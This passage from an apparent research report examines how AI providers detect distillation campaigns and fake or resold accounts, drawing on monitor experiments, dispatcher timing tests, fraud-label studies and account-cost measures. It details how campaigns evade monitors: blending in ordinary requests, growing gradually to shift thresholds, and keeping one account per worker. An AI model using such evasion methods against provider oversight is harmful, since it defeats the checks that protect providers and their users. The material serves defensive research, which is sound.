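FRAUDAR, applied to accounts and the subjects they asked about, caught no more than 1% of the maths campaigns in the 24 development weeks. Tests of each account alone did no better. FRAUDAR probably did poorly because a shared subject links accounts much more loosely than a shared Page or restaurant. Thousands of honest people ask about maths, and few of them are connected.

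Mixing in ordinary requests hid the maths campaign from two versions of the monitor, but not from the version that uses the direction in which an account departs from normal. An account that sends half maths requests and half ordinary ones departs half as far as an account that sends only maths requests, but in the same direction. Fifty accounts that depart in the same direction stand out even if each departs only slightly. This version resists camouflage much as FRAUDAR does, but without a guarantee. In weekly groups that included less active accounts, it caught 96% of the mixed campaigns.

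When the version that weighs size raised an alarm in the development weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign. But it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts, so an investigator would still have to find the rest.

Imitating ordinary users also made the stolen answers less useful. Khilar trained a small model on what each campaign would have collected from 3,000 requests. The maths campaign raised the model's score on a test of school maths by 10.4 points, while the campaigns that evaded every detector raised it by at most 4.4. This comparison used one small model and one test of 400 problems, and the result held only for a model that lacked the skill. Another model that already knew some maths gained about 10 points from 100 questions, however well the campaign had disguised them, so a distiller whose model needs only a few examples loses little by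 imitating ordinary users.

The campaign could also evade the monitor by growing gradually, because the threshold depends on past weeks, which would then include the campaign's own activity. When the simulated campaign grew gradually over the eight weeks before the test, the direction version caught it only 32% of the time, down from 98%, and the other two versions caught it 2% of the time or less. Nelson and colleagues' attackers exploited retraining in much the same way. Khilar recommends keeping a frozen copy of the old data and thresholds to compare with the new ones.

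### How innocent groups hide a campaign

The false alarm rate of 1.8% to 1.9% applies to weekly groups of accounts, not individual accounts. Khilar kept the rate this low by basing the monitor's threshold on the most unusual groups of ordinary users in past weeks. Such groups can form when a homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, or when a company's software sends similar requests from several accounts. The monitor can detect only campaigns that stand out more than these groups, a limit Khilar calls the benign-coordination barrier.

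Suppose that an innocent group behaves exactly like the campaign and turns up in a share π of weeks. A monitor that catches the campaign with probability d will raise a false alarm with the same probability whenever the innocent group is there, so its false alarm rate is at least π × d. If the provider accepts a false alarm rate of at most α, then

d ≤ α / π

If such a class of students turns up in one week out of ten and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, a monitor that reads only requests can catch the campaign at most 10% of the time. Sun and colleagues' proof about split tasks uses the same kind of reasoning.

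The match is rarely perfect, however, and a persistent campaign gives the provider more evidence every week. If D measures how much the monitor's weekly scores differ with and without the campaign, the best possible test needs on average about

ln(1/α) / D

weeks to detect it. With α at 1% and D at 0.46, that is ten weeks. If the operator halves the difference by imitating ordinary users better, it becomes twenty. Imitation therefore delays detection without preventing it, as long as some difference remains. But the delay may be all that a distiller needs, since Zhipu made its 3.4 million exchanges in 17 days.

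Companies often compare models by running a standard set of problems through each one, known as benchmarking, and may use several accounts to do it faster. The monitor raised an alarm for this kind of benchmarking as often as for distillation. In the development weeks, it caught campaigns of maths questions written by people even more often than campaigns of machine-written ones. It was detecting that accounts shared an unusual subject, whatever the reason. A provider can use an alarm to decide which accounts to investigate, but the alarm doesn't justify banning them.

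How much ordinary users coordinate also changes over time. Khilar compared the real accounts with the same requests shuffled among them, where a score of 1 means that accounts moved together no more than chance would produce. The score was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones. A provider therefore has to keep measuring this, and on its own traffic, since WildChat's casual users may behave quite differently from business customers.

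### Too few accounts to find

The 50 campaign accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each group, a far larger share than in any real service. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. A campaign with 5,000 accounts would exceed 2.5% only on a service with fewer than 200,000 accounts.

In one test, Khilar kept the campaign the same and increased the total number of accounts from 250 to 10,000. The version of the monitor that weighs size went from catching every campaign to catching none. When told which 50 accounts to score, it still gave them a score above the threshold at every population size. It had missed the campaigns because it ranked ordinary groups higher when choosing which accounts to score. Scoring several groups helped when Khilar set the threshold using knowledge of the test data.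 With a threshold that a provider could set in advance, scoring several groups raised false alarms about 5% of the time in populations of 5,000 or more.

A campaign is much easier to find when some of its accounts are already known. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts and had it add the 50 others whose behaviour varied most closely with theirs, it recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign among 2,500 to 10,000 accounts. The monitor only had to compare accounts with the known ones, instead of searching through countless possible groups. It was also given the campaign's size, which made the test easier. Still, the result suggests that a few shared payment cards, or a report from another company, could expose a large campaign that the monitor would miss on its own.

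Monitors may still be unable to detect campaigns that forward real users' requests. An operator without users must find or write requests that are both useful and ordinary, and in Khilar's tests the operator ran short of them. Moonshot had real customers who wrote such requests every day. If the forwarding accounts look just like the customers' own accounts would, no monitor can distinguish them by their requests. Khilar did not simulate such a campaign, so it is unknown whether forwarding leaves some other trace, such as a mixture of several people's interests in one account.

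These results come from one researcher and one public set of conversations. But Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and published all of them, including the 74 that failed, so the good results are unlikely to be cherry-picked.

### Recognising the software behind the accounts

Even if an operator's requests look innocent, some software has to decide which account sends each one. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, calls this software the dispatcher and tries to recognise it from when each request arrived and when its answer ended.

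Many distillation programs run a small number of workers, or parallel processes. Each worker sends a request, waits for the full answer and then sends the next one, often from a different account. If eight workers share forty accounts, no more than eight requests are ever in progress at once, and when one account's request finishes, another account often sends one soon after. Forty accounts with independent owners would not show this pattern.

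Khilar measures this turn-taking with the ratio

R = variance of the number of requests in progress across the whole group / sum of the variances for each account

Variance measures how much a number fluctuates. For independent accounts, R is about 1. If every worker is busy a share p of the time and picks one of M accounts at random for each request, then

R = (1 − p) / (1 − p/M)

With p at 80% and 40 accounts, R is about 0.2, because the accounts' ups and downs mostly cancel out. Khilar compared several kinds of group on a small test service with simulated users.

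| Who controls the accounts | R |
|---|---|
| 40 unrelated users | 1.11 |
| A campaign with 6 workers that choose among 40 accounts at random | 0.10 |
| A company with 4 workers that choose among its own 10 accounts | 0.10 |
| 8 workers that each keep to one account | 1.01 |

Some dispatchers go through the accounts in a fixed order. Accounts next to each other in that order tend to be active at overlapping times, so a provider can work out the order from its own logs.

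The method is most useful after another detector has confidently identified a few accounts. Khilar quotes one provider as saying that its content classifiers ban tens of thousands of distillation accounts, often in less than two hours, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. Starting from a fifth of a campaign's accounts, Khilar ranked the other 742 or so accounts on the test service by how well their timing fitted the campaign. With 20 minutes of data, a random campaign account ranked above a random unrelated one 92% to 100% of the time for several kinds of dispatcher. Results were similar when Khilar added simulated campaigns to the records of 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts on a commercial AI service.

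Timing helped much less when dispatchers kept using one account for a while, and the figure fell to between 64% and 81%. It didn't help at all when agents used one account for a whole task.

Searching without any known accounts was harder. On the test service, Khilar found groups that went through their accounts in a fixed order. The same search failed to find simulated groups of this kind in the commercial service's records, where real traffic was much noisier. But the detectors found two real groups there, of 46 and 56 accounts, whose members had each sent almost exactly the same number of requests. Khilar concluded that software was distributing requests among each group's accounts in turn. Khilar found one of the two groups only by searching again after seeing the first results, so it is weaker evidence.

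When Khilar tested random groups of accounts from the commercial service, at least 96% of the groups raised no alarm. If campaigns are rare, the false alarms from the remaining groups, up to 4%, could still overwhelm a provider. The legitimate company in the table looks exactly like a campaign, because a firm with many jobs to run may also divide them among its accounts. Timing can show that accounts share software, but not what the accounts are used for.

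### Testing a suspected link

A provider can also run an experiment on a suspected group of accounts. In Khilar's November tests, the provider delayed the end of about half the answers, chosen secretly at random, by 0.15 seconds. If a worker waited for a delayed answer before sending its next request from another account, that request came late too. Because the provider chose the delays at random, it could calculate exactly how likely the pattern was to arise by chance. At the threshold Khilar used, the test did not link any unrelated users. It worked against simple campaign software, but irregular pauses between requests hid the effect.

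Khilar's October work simulated a slower, twelve-week experiment in which the provider restricted a flagged group of accounts during randomly chosen weeks and watched whether its work moved to other accounts. The test detected every campaign that moved its work, but it also raised an alarm for 82% to 98% of honest teams whose accounts shared a queue of work.

Some campaigns leave no trace in the timing of their requests. If each worker keeps to its own account, the provider's records look the same as those of independent customers who each run one program. Requests that arrive at random from many real users and are sent through randomly chosen accounts also look like unrelated traffic. Khilar proved that no timing test can separate such campaigns from honest customers who behave the same way.

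Keeping to one account can slow the operator down, though. When each account had a tight limit on requests and the operator could run only a few workers at once, keeping to one account gave 55% to 61% of the throughput of rotating among accounts. With generous limits, it didn't reduce throughput. A provider can therefore make evasion slower by limiting how much each account can do, even if it can't recognise the operator.

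## How does each defender learn that it was wrong?

Khilar had added the campaigns to the data and so knew which ones the monitors missed. A real defender learns of a mistake only if somebody reports it or goes looking for it. Mail providers hear from users within hours and card issuers hear from cardholders within weeks, but an AI company may never get a report.

### Votes on email

Mail users label messages by pressing "spam" or "not spam", though they often aren't sure which is right. *Shades of Gray*, a study of hard-to-classify emails, cites a 2010 survey in which 57% of people who had opened spam said they did so on purpose because they could not tell whether it was spam. A provider can tolerate this confusion because many people receive the same mailing. If each reader votes correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 25 readers will be wrong about once in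 2,700 mailings.

Spammers can also vote on whether a message is spam. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes spammers who used hijacked webmail accounts to mark their own messages "not spam". The filter then treated the messages as legitimate, and the machines that sent them could keep sending for longer. Ramachandran and colleagues used four months of votes from a large webmail provider to develop a clustering method for finding the hijacked accounts. An AI company that relaxed its classifiers whenever users complained about refusals would be open to the same trick.

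### What a card issuer learns, and when

Card issuers get labels in three ways. Investigators phone the cardholders whose payments the detector rates as riskiest, and usually get an answer quickly. Other cardholders dispute payments they did not make, often after checking a statement. After some time, such as a month, the issuer assumes the remaining payments were honest. A fraud that nobody noticed therefore enters the training data as an honest payment.

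In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) measured how this affects a detector, using real payments by European cardholders. Their 2013 data contained about 160,000 payments a day, of which about 304 were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 alerts a day and that the labels for all other payments arrived after seven days. Even if every alert were right, investigators would find only about a third of the day's frauds.

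Late labels can be out of date when they arrive, because criminals change their methods and honest customers change their habits. The detectors' precision fell substantially in December, when people shop differently. The investigators' labels are recent, but they suffer from selection bias because they cover only payments that the detector chose for looking risky. A new detector trained only on these labels learns to separate fraud from honest payments that resemble it, and may judge ordinary payments badly.

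Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained two detectors, one on the 700 payments that investigators had checked in the past week and the other on all the payments from 16 earlier days. For each new payment, they averaged the two detectors' probabilities of fraud. The table shows what share of the 100 daily alerts were frauds.

| Labels used for training | 2013 data | 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 54.0% | 54.9% |
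| Both kinds, pooled in one detector | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Investigators' labels only | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| Two separate detectors, averaged | 69.7% | 65.7% |

With the same number of phone calls, the separate detectors found about 13 more frauds a day in the 2013 data than the pooled one. The pooled detector was trained on the same kinds of label, but the 700 recent labels had little effect among some 2.5 million older ones. It did worse even than the detector trained on only those 700.

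*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) confirmed the result on more than 75 million payments. The researchers also joined months from different times of year to create sudden changes in behaviour. After the change, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7% with the combined method and by 12.5% with late labels only. The detector that used only investigators' labels was good at picking out the riskiest payments but by far the worst at ranking all of them.

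Statisticians often correct selection bias by giving each labelled item the weight

w = share of all payments that investigators check / chance that they check a payment like this one

If investigators check one payment in 1,600 overall, a kind of payment they always check gets a weight of 1/1,600, and a kind they check once in 16,000 gets a weight of 10. These weights make the labelled payments resemble the whole stream. But weighting made the alerts less precise, because it almost ignored the suspicious payments, which are the most useful for training a detector. Weighting also can't correct for kinds of payment that investigators never check.

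Investigators could also check some payments at random. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expected them to ignore requests to do so, since each random check would replace a check on a riskier payment. At the 2013 fraud rate, 100 random calls a day would find about one fraud every five days, compared with about 70 frauds a day for the combined method. Other researchers have still looked for better ways to choose which payments to label, as in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018).

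### What a provider learns from its own bans

The same bias would be worse at an AI company that learned only from accounts it had already flagged. Suppose 60 of a campaign's 100 accounts send requests in hurried bursts and the other 40 work slowly. The company's detector flags 54 of the hurried accounts (90%) and 2 of the slow ones (5%). Investigators confirm that all 56 flagged accounts belong to the campaign, and the company bans them.

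The company then trains its next detector, assuming that every account it did not ban is innocent. The training data now contain 38 slow campaign accounts labelled innocent and only two labelled bad, so the new detector learns to treat slow accounts as safe. If the company tests its old detector against these labels, the detector appears to have caught the whole campaign, although it missed 44 accounts.

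When a fraudulent payment is labeled legitimate, the cardholder can often correct the label by disputing the payment. Victims of AI misuse seldom know that a model was involved, so the wrong labels stay in the data. Random checks would help only a little, and they would require investigators to read the conversations of people nobody suspected. If investigators checked 1,000 random accounts and found no misuse, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of all accounts were bad. On a service with a million accounts, there could still be nearly 3,000 bad ones.

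Providers learn more from appeals about the opposite mistake, banning innocent people. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. In the previous half-year, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. Users appealed about 3.5% of bans in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%.

Successful appeals in 2026 amount to about 0.4% of all bans in that period. The true share of wrongful bans is probably higher, since many innocent people don't appeal, but well below 11%, since an operator who loses a thousand accounts has little reason to appeal each ban.

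### A simulated provider

Researchers outside the AI companies have even less data. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) found no public labelled data on misuse of language models. Lee argues that providers have strong reasons not to release any, because the data would reveal how much misuse got through, create legal risks and show attackers which behaviour gets them detected.

Lee simulated a fictional provider with honest users and several kinds of misuse campaign. A simulated distillation campaign averages about 12 accounts, which behave like casual users at first and then start collecting answers. When the provider suspends some of them, a skilled operator moves the work to the others. The campaign ends once it has lost 70% of its accounts.

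Lee gave the simulated sessions labels at three levels:

1. Oracle labels are the truth, available at once. Only the simulator has them.
2. Golden labels are the cases that investigators have confirmed. They are correct, but they typically arrive 14 to 90 days late and miss many cases.
3. Operational labels come from the provider's own suspensions. They are also late, and they include innocent users and miss many attackers.

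Lee trained a detector on the operational labels, since a real provider would mostly have those, and tested it against all three. In the table, a detector that ranks every malicious session above every harmless one scores 1. Random guessing would score about the same as the share of malicious sessions, so about 0.03 if 3% of sessions are malicious.

| Labels used for the test | Sessions labelled malicious | Score | Malicious sessions caught at a 1% false positive rate |
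|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 1.47% | 0.313 | 37.9% |
| Golden | 0.70% | 0.609 | 80.1% |
| Oracle | 3.22% | 0.993 | 99.3% |

The detector and the sessions are the same in every row. Among 100,000 test sessions, 3,220 are malicious, but investigators have confirmed only 700 of them. If a perfect detector flagged all 3,220, only 22% of its flags would count as correct under the golden labels. A provider that compares detectors using its own labels could therefore reject the better one because it finds cases that nobody has confirmed.

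Delayed labels cause a similar error. In the simulation, investigators eventually identify only 10% of distillation sessions, with a median delay of 90 days, but they resolve attempts to overload the service in under a day. Recent sessions look more innocent than they are, so Lee removed the last part of the simulated period before training.

Lee also had to decide how much of an account's history to relabel once investigators confirmed it was bad. A distillation account is malicious from the start, so all its sessions can be relabelled. Someone who ends up using jailbreaks may have looked like a curious researcher at first. Relabelling those early sessions would give the detector information nobody had at the time and make it look better in tests than it would be in use.

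Because misuse was rare, the detector could rank sessions well and still fail to name the type of attack, which it had to do so that the right team could respond. About 98% of sessions were benign, so when the detector chose the most likely type, it almost always chose "benign". It identified virtually no distillation this way, with an F1 score of 0.00 out of 1.

Lee then changed the rule, without retraining the detector, so that it called a session benign only if it was at least 95% sure. Otherwise it chose the attack type whose probability exceeded that type's threshold by the largest factor. The F1 score for distillation rose to 0.65, and the average F1 score over all nine types, including "benign", rose from 0.295 to 0.489. But the detector became worse at recognising networks of fake accounts, and it still hardly ever recognised the misuse of agents.

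The near-perfect oracle score doesn't predict performance on a real service, because the detector relied on signs of misuse that Lee built into the simulation. Real operators may not show these signs, which include shared devices and regular timing. Lee also set the delays and labelling errors by hand, so the size of the gap between the rows depends on those choices. The simulation is better evidence of how poor labels can make a good detector look bad than of how often this happens.

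### Substitutes for labels

AI companies can get some labels from decoys, as Brightmail did with its unused mailboxes. Lee mentions that Pillar Security's decoy AI services recorded about 972 attack sessions a day for 40 days. Labels from decoys are nearly certain to be correct, but decoys attract people who search the internet for unprotected systems, so companies learn little from them about campaigns that open ordinary accounts with a provider.

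Companies can also pay testers to attack their systems. A company knows exactly which traffic came from its testers, but testers may not behave like criminals. The same limitation applies to the six testers who attacked Brown and colleagues' monitor.

Outside reports are valuable because they don't depend on the provider's detector. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a system that combines the company's own detection with user reports. Security companies sometimes see attacks from the victim's side. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on a method of stealing data through hotel networks. Anthropic had also observed this method in the activity of a suspected Russian espionage group using Claude.

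A provider could use partners' reports of misuse to estimate how much its detector misses. If partners reported 50 misuse accounts and the detector had already flagged 30 of them, it would seem to catch about 60% of misuse accounts. The estimate assumes that the partners' cases are typical. If partners mostly notice clumsy attackers, the real figure is lower.

The closest equivalent to a cardholder is a customer whose access key has been stolen. That customer can see unexpected use on the bill and report it, much as a cardholder disputes a payment. In one case that Anthropic describes, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. When the operator of a campaign opens and pays for the accounts, there is no such customer to report the misuse.

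Published case reports help other companies recognise similar campaigns, but they are a poor guide to how common each kind is. Anthropic says that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

A larger Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious computer activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. The researchers matched 13,873 actions by these accounts to a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

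About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack capabilities, mostly malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one system to another inside a network. Those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Technical skill and the number of methods used were only weakly related to risk. The group behind the espionage campaign of September 2025 had the maximum score, but it used about as many methods as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it had Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence with little supervision.

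These findings can help investigators decide which banned accounts deserve the most attention. They can't show how well any of these signs separates attackers from honest users, because the sample contains no honest users. Professional security testers, for example, also move between systems inside a network, but with the owner's permission.

The sample also leaves out attackers Anthropic did not detect, and the researchers kept only accounts with enough detail to classify. About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code. Attackers may prefer it, but its long tasks may also leave more detail than short chats do.

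In the study, the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. If Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at finding riskier accounts, relative to the others, the share would have risen this much with no change in the attackers. They point out that accounts also made more requests for work inside networks, with searches for user accounts up 8.9%. But better detection of such work would produce the same pattern.

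Anthropic has since used the findings to update its classifiers and to look for more of the behaviour that marked the highest-risk accounts. This should catch more attackers of that kind. It will also make them more common in the next sample of banned accounts, even if they have not become more common among attackers.

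## What would make fake and resold accounts costly?

When a provider bans an account, the operator loses only what it costs to get another. Mail providers and banks benefit from identities that are expensive to replace, such as a sender's good record or a customer's file at a bank. An AI company can also make its accounts more expensive to replace, but honest customers will bear part of the cost.

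### One party posing as many

When one person poses as many members of a network, computer scientists call it a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines when a network of computers that know each other only through messages can prevent this. Suppose a network keeps copies of a file on five members' computers in case some fail. If one person secretly runs all five, they can destroy every copy.

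Douceur showed that a newcomer can pose as several members of a network unless a trusted authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party, or the network meets conditions that are unrealistic at large scale.

Without an authority to vouch for them, two newcomers can prove directly that they are distinct only by doing something that one could not do alone. For example, the network can give each newcomer a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer busy for one minute. The newcomer must find a text that, hashed with a random value from the network, gives a code ending in a certain number of zeros. Each extra zero doubles the work, but the network can check the solution instantly.

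An attacker whose machines are ρ times as powerful as the weakest honest member's can still solve ρ puzzles in the same minute and so present ρ identities. The network must also test everyone at once, because if it tests newcomers as they arrive, a single ordinary computer can solve one puzzle after another and present 1,440 identities in a day. If the network accepts any newcomer whom three members vouch for, an attacker who controls three identities can add as many more as they like.

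People sign up to AI services at all hours, so a puzzle on the sign-up page has the same weakness. Douceur found that a storage test can avoid it. The network gives each newcomer a large amount of data to store and keeps requesting pieces of it, so the newcomer can't reuse the space for another identity. A monthly subscription has a similar effect, because someone with 1,000 paid accounts pays 1,000 fees every month.

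An AI company is better placed than Douceur's network because it decides who may have an account. But it doesn't know who its applicants are, so it has to rely on someone who does, such as a bank, a phone company or a government. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, such an authority has to ensure that nobody holds two identities, which in practice takes manual or face-to-face checks, and it has to find and cancel stolen identities.

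Banks come closest to this standard. They check who their customers are and cancel a card when its owner reports a theft. The banks that serve merchants were also the hardest part of the spam business to replace. Email has much weaker authorities, since anyone can buy a domain for under a dollar. The main obstacle for a spammer is the time it takes to build a good record. Blocklists effectively cancel stolen identities by listing infected computers.

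### Where the accounts come from

Operators of misuse campaigns often buy access from third parties. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports that sellers offer it at 70% to 90% off the usual subscription price. A $20 subscription would then cost $2 to $6, and the seller presumably pays even less. Okta, which sells log-in software, traced this supply to fake sign-ups and accounts stolen from real customers. Google Cloud also describes people automating registration and repeatedly using free trials to get anonymous access to the best models.

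The resale network of more than 20,000 accounts that Anthropic described in February was of this kind. Its accounts were spread across Anthropic's own service and the cloud companies that also sell Claude, and whenever Anthropic banned one, another replaced it. The network carried unrelated customers' requests along with the distillers', and those other customers presumably helped pay for the accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, which gives Chinese users with no interest in distillation a reason to buy from resellers too.

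In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The advisory calls these resellers "transfer stations". It also describes companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, and intermediaries that automatically disguise the technical details of their users' requests.

Other operators steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid account. In the operations Anthropic reported in September, one criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. The same loose group also took AI keys from the companies that supplied the victims' software. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, criminals also steal keys to run "tailor-made" hacking tools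 that actually rely on public models.

A stolen key bypasses all sign-up checks because the real customer has already passed them. But it usually works only until the customer notices the charges.

*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured another source of cheap access. The researchers searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for software that turns the free version of an AI product into a service for other programs. One such project used a restaurant chain's customer service chatbot to write code.

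They found 513 projects that together drew on 64 AI services, and 93% of the projects appeared in 2026. That overstates the growth somewhat, because 283 of them contained code older than the project itself. Ten projects had 89% of all the stars, GitHub's equivalent of a Like, while the median project had one.

Hou and colleagues traced 1,588 routes by which this software reached a model. On 19%, the software could choose among several accounts and so use up several free allowances. On the rest, a user can presumably take only the allowance of one account or one anonymous visitor. The study covers only free access and public code, so it leaves out shared subscriptions and any private software that large resellers use.

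Rules alone evidently impose little burden on the people who break them. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 already prohibited at least one of the practices involved, such as automated access or account sharing. Only 35 restricted the use of several accounts or repeated claims to free offers.

### What each check costs

The simplest measure is to ask for a payment card before a free trial. Stripe, which processes payments for many AI companies, can then compare the card and other details with what it has seen elsewhere. According to Stripe, one in six sign-ups at AI companies comes from a bad actor it already knows. A narrower Stripe figure, cited by Hou and colleagues, is that 7.4% of sign-ups at AI companies show signs of one person using several accounts.

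Subscription Insider's *Stripe’s AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout* reports that Stripe blocked more than 3.3 million risky sign-ups for eight AI businesses in a single month. Stripe says that 95% of the free trials it blocks as fraudulent are fraudulent. If the same rate held for those sign-ups, about 165,000 of them were legitimate. Stripe produced these figures about its own product, and outsiders can't check them.

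After one of Stripe's clients blocked fraudulent accounts, the share of its trial users who went on to pay rose from one in 25 to one in three, according to Fortune (2026). If the number of paying customers stayed the same, the client lost 22 of every 25 sign-ups without losing any revenue. Free trials are expensive for AI companies because every answer uses computing power, so they have a commercial reason to make this abuse harder even when nobody is harmed.

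Anthropic has also strengthened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which operators had exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. OpenAI's trusted access scheme for security workers reserves some abilities for people it has vetted. The table compares these and other measures.

| Measure | Cost to someone who wants many accounts | Cost to an honest user |
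|---|---|---|
| Payment card for a free trial | A different card for each account | People without a card can't try the service |
| Identity document | Stolen or rented documents | Delay, less privacy, and exclusion for people without documents |
| Low limits on new accounts | More accounts, or a wait before using them | A slow start for anyone with a large job |
| Vetting for sensitive work | A convincing professional identity for each account | Paperwork, and refusals for students and hobbyists |
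| Resellers must identify their customers | No more hiding among a reseller's other customers | Less privacy, and possibly higher prices |

The security agencies' advisory suggests several signs of abuse that a limit on new accounts would also address. They include accounts that reach maximum use immediately, accounts that use far more than expected for their subscription, and single accounts with as much traffic as a large business.

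The effect of such a limit is easy to estimate with the break-even condition for spam. If an account costs R, allows q requests a day and lasts t days before the provider bans it, then accounts add

R / (q × t)

to the cost of each answer. Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through about 3,500 accounts at its peak. Suppose each account cost $5 and lasted ten days. Accounts would then have added about 0.06 cents to each answer. If Anthropic had limited every account to 100 requests a day, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts, and the cost would have risen to 0.5 cents.

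That is still cheap for a distiller who values an answer at one cent. But the three factors multiply, so the provider could double the cost again by banning accounts in five days instead of ten, or raise it tenfold by requiring proof of identity that costs $50 to fake. Using more accounts would also make the campaign easier to detect, since Khilar's monitors failed when a campaign had too small a share of all accounts.

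A limit that applies only to new accounts is weaker, because an operator can open thousands of accounts and leave them unused until the limit expires. As with Douceur's puzzles, waiting takes very little effort if one party can do it for many identities. The provider can avoid this by raising the limit as the customer spends money, rather than as time passes. The operator then has to pay for every account, while honest customers pay for answers they wanted anyway.

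Fortune describes a related idea, in which customers pay for AI services continuously in digital currency as they use them. That would remove the free allowance that many resellers depend on. But if these payments include less information about the payer than card payments do, the provider would lose one of its best ways to link accounts.

These measures don't cover accounts at a cloud company or reseller unless that company applies them too. Card networks solved a similar problem by holding a merchant's bank responsible for the merchant. An AI company could likewise require each reseller to attach a stable code to every customer's requests and to investigate when a code draws complaints. The AI company wouldn't need the customer's name. A reseller could invent codes, but the AI company could then cut off the reseller entirely.

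### What AI companies tell each other

An operator banned by one AI company can go to another, so the companies have begun to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to congressional testimony by its director, Meserole (2026).

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that members signed in March 2025 to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks. The members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. These collections are the closest counterpart to Brightmail's fingerprints, since a jailbreak that one company has seen may well work on another's model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*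 reported in April 2026 that the three companies were also using the forum to detect distillation. Anthropic says it also shares technical indicators with cloud companies and the authorities.

Sharing information about accounts is harder than sharing spam blocklists. A computer has the same IP address whichever mail server it connects to, and a card has the same number in every shop, but an account number at one AI company means nothing to another. The companies therefore have to compare something the accounts have in common, such as a payment card or an IP address. Payment processors can already do this, which is why Stripe recognises so many of the people who register.

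Companies would also need to share reports of abusive accounts quickly. Mail servers could check a blocklist before accepting each message. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If companies exchanged reports only once a month, they would usually learn about a group of accounts after the operator had replaced it.

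The forum also doesn't include every developer. The advisory names Grok among the models that Chinese companies copied, but Grok's developer was not one of the six members listed in Meserole's testimony. According to the advisory, distillers spread their work over several providers and switch automatically when one blocks them. A provider that doesn't share information can therefore become the easiest one to copy from.

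The advisory recommends that American AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers compare activity with one another, but it doesn't require it. The White House had already accused mostly Chinese groups of using proxy accounts to copy American models, in a memo that Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the government's plan would worry China's AI companies much.

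Another of the advisory's recommendations would lower the value of an account rather than raise its price. It advises companies that suspect distillation to alter their answers subtly, to make them less useful for training. This would not always work, because distillers already check the quality of what they collect to detect such changes. It would also be harsh on honest customers. A company that benchmarks models from several accounts looks very much like a distiller to Khilar's monitor. If the provider altered the answers, the company's test results would be wrong, and it would have no ban to appeal.

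The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) acknowledges that every common distillation method also has innocent uses. For instance, a distiller may try to copy a model's reasoning by asking it to grade answers and explain the grades, but a developer may ask for the same thing to test their own software.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. Suppose someone uses all six members' models, and each company wrongly bans one customer in a thousand. If the companies make these mistakes independently, the person will practically never lose access to all six. If each company automatically banned everyone on the others' lists, the chance of losing access to all six would be about 0.6%.

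Companies can avoid most of this harm by treating a report as a reason to investigate. Khilar's monitor was far better at finding the rest of a campaign when it started from some of the campaign's known accounts. A company could start from another company's report in the same way, and ban only accounts whose behaviour on its own service supports the suspicion.

### Competition law

Competitors who share customer information can use it to fix prices or shut someone out, which antitrust law forbids. According to FDD (2026), a think tank in Washington, a legal opinion on information sharing made an exception for anything that might reveal business details or affect prices. FDD says this makes AI companies cautious, because evidence of distillation can include large amounts of user data. In July 2025 the American government proposed a centre where companies could share information about AI threats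 with each other and the authorities.

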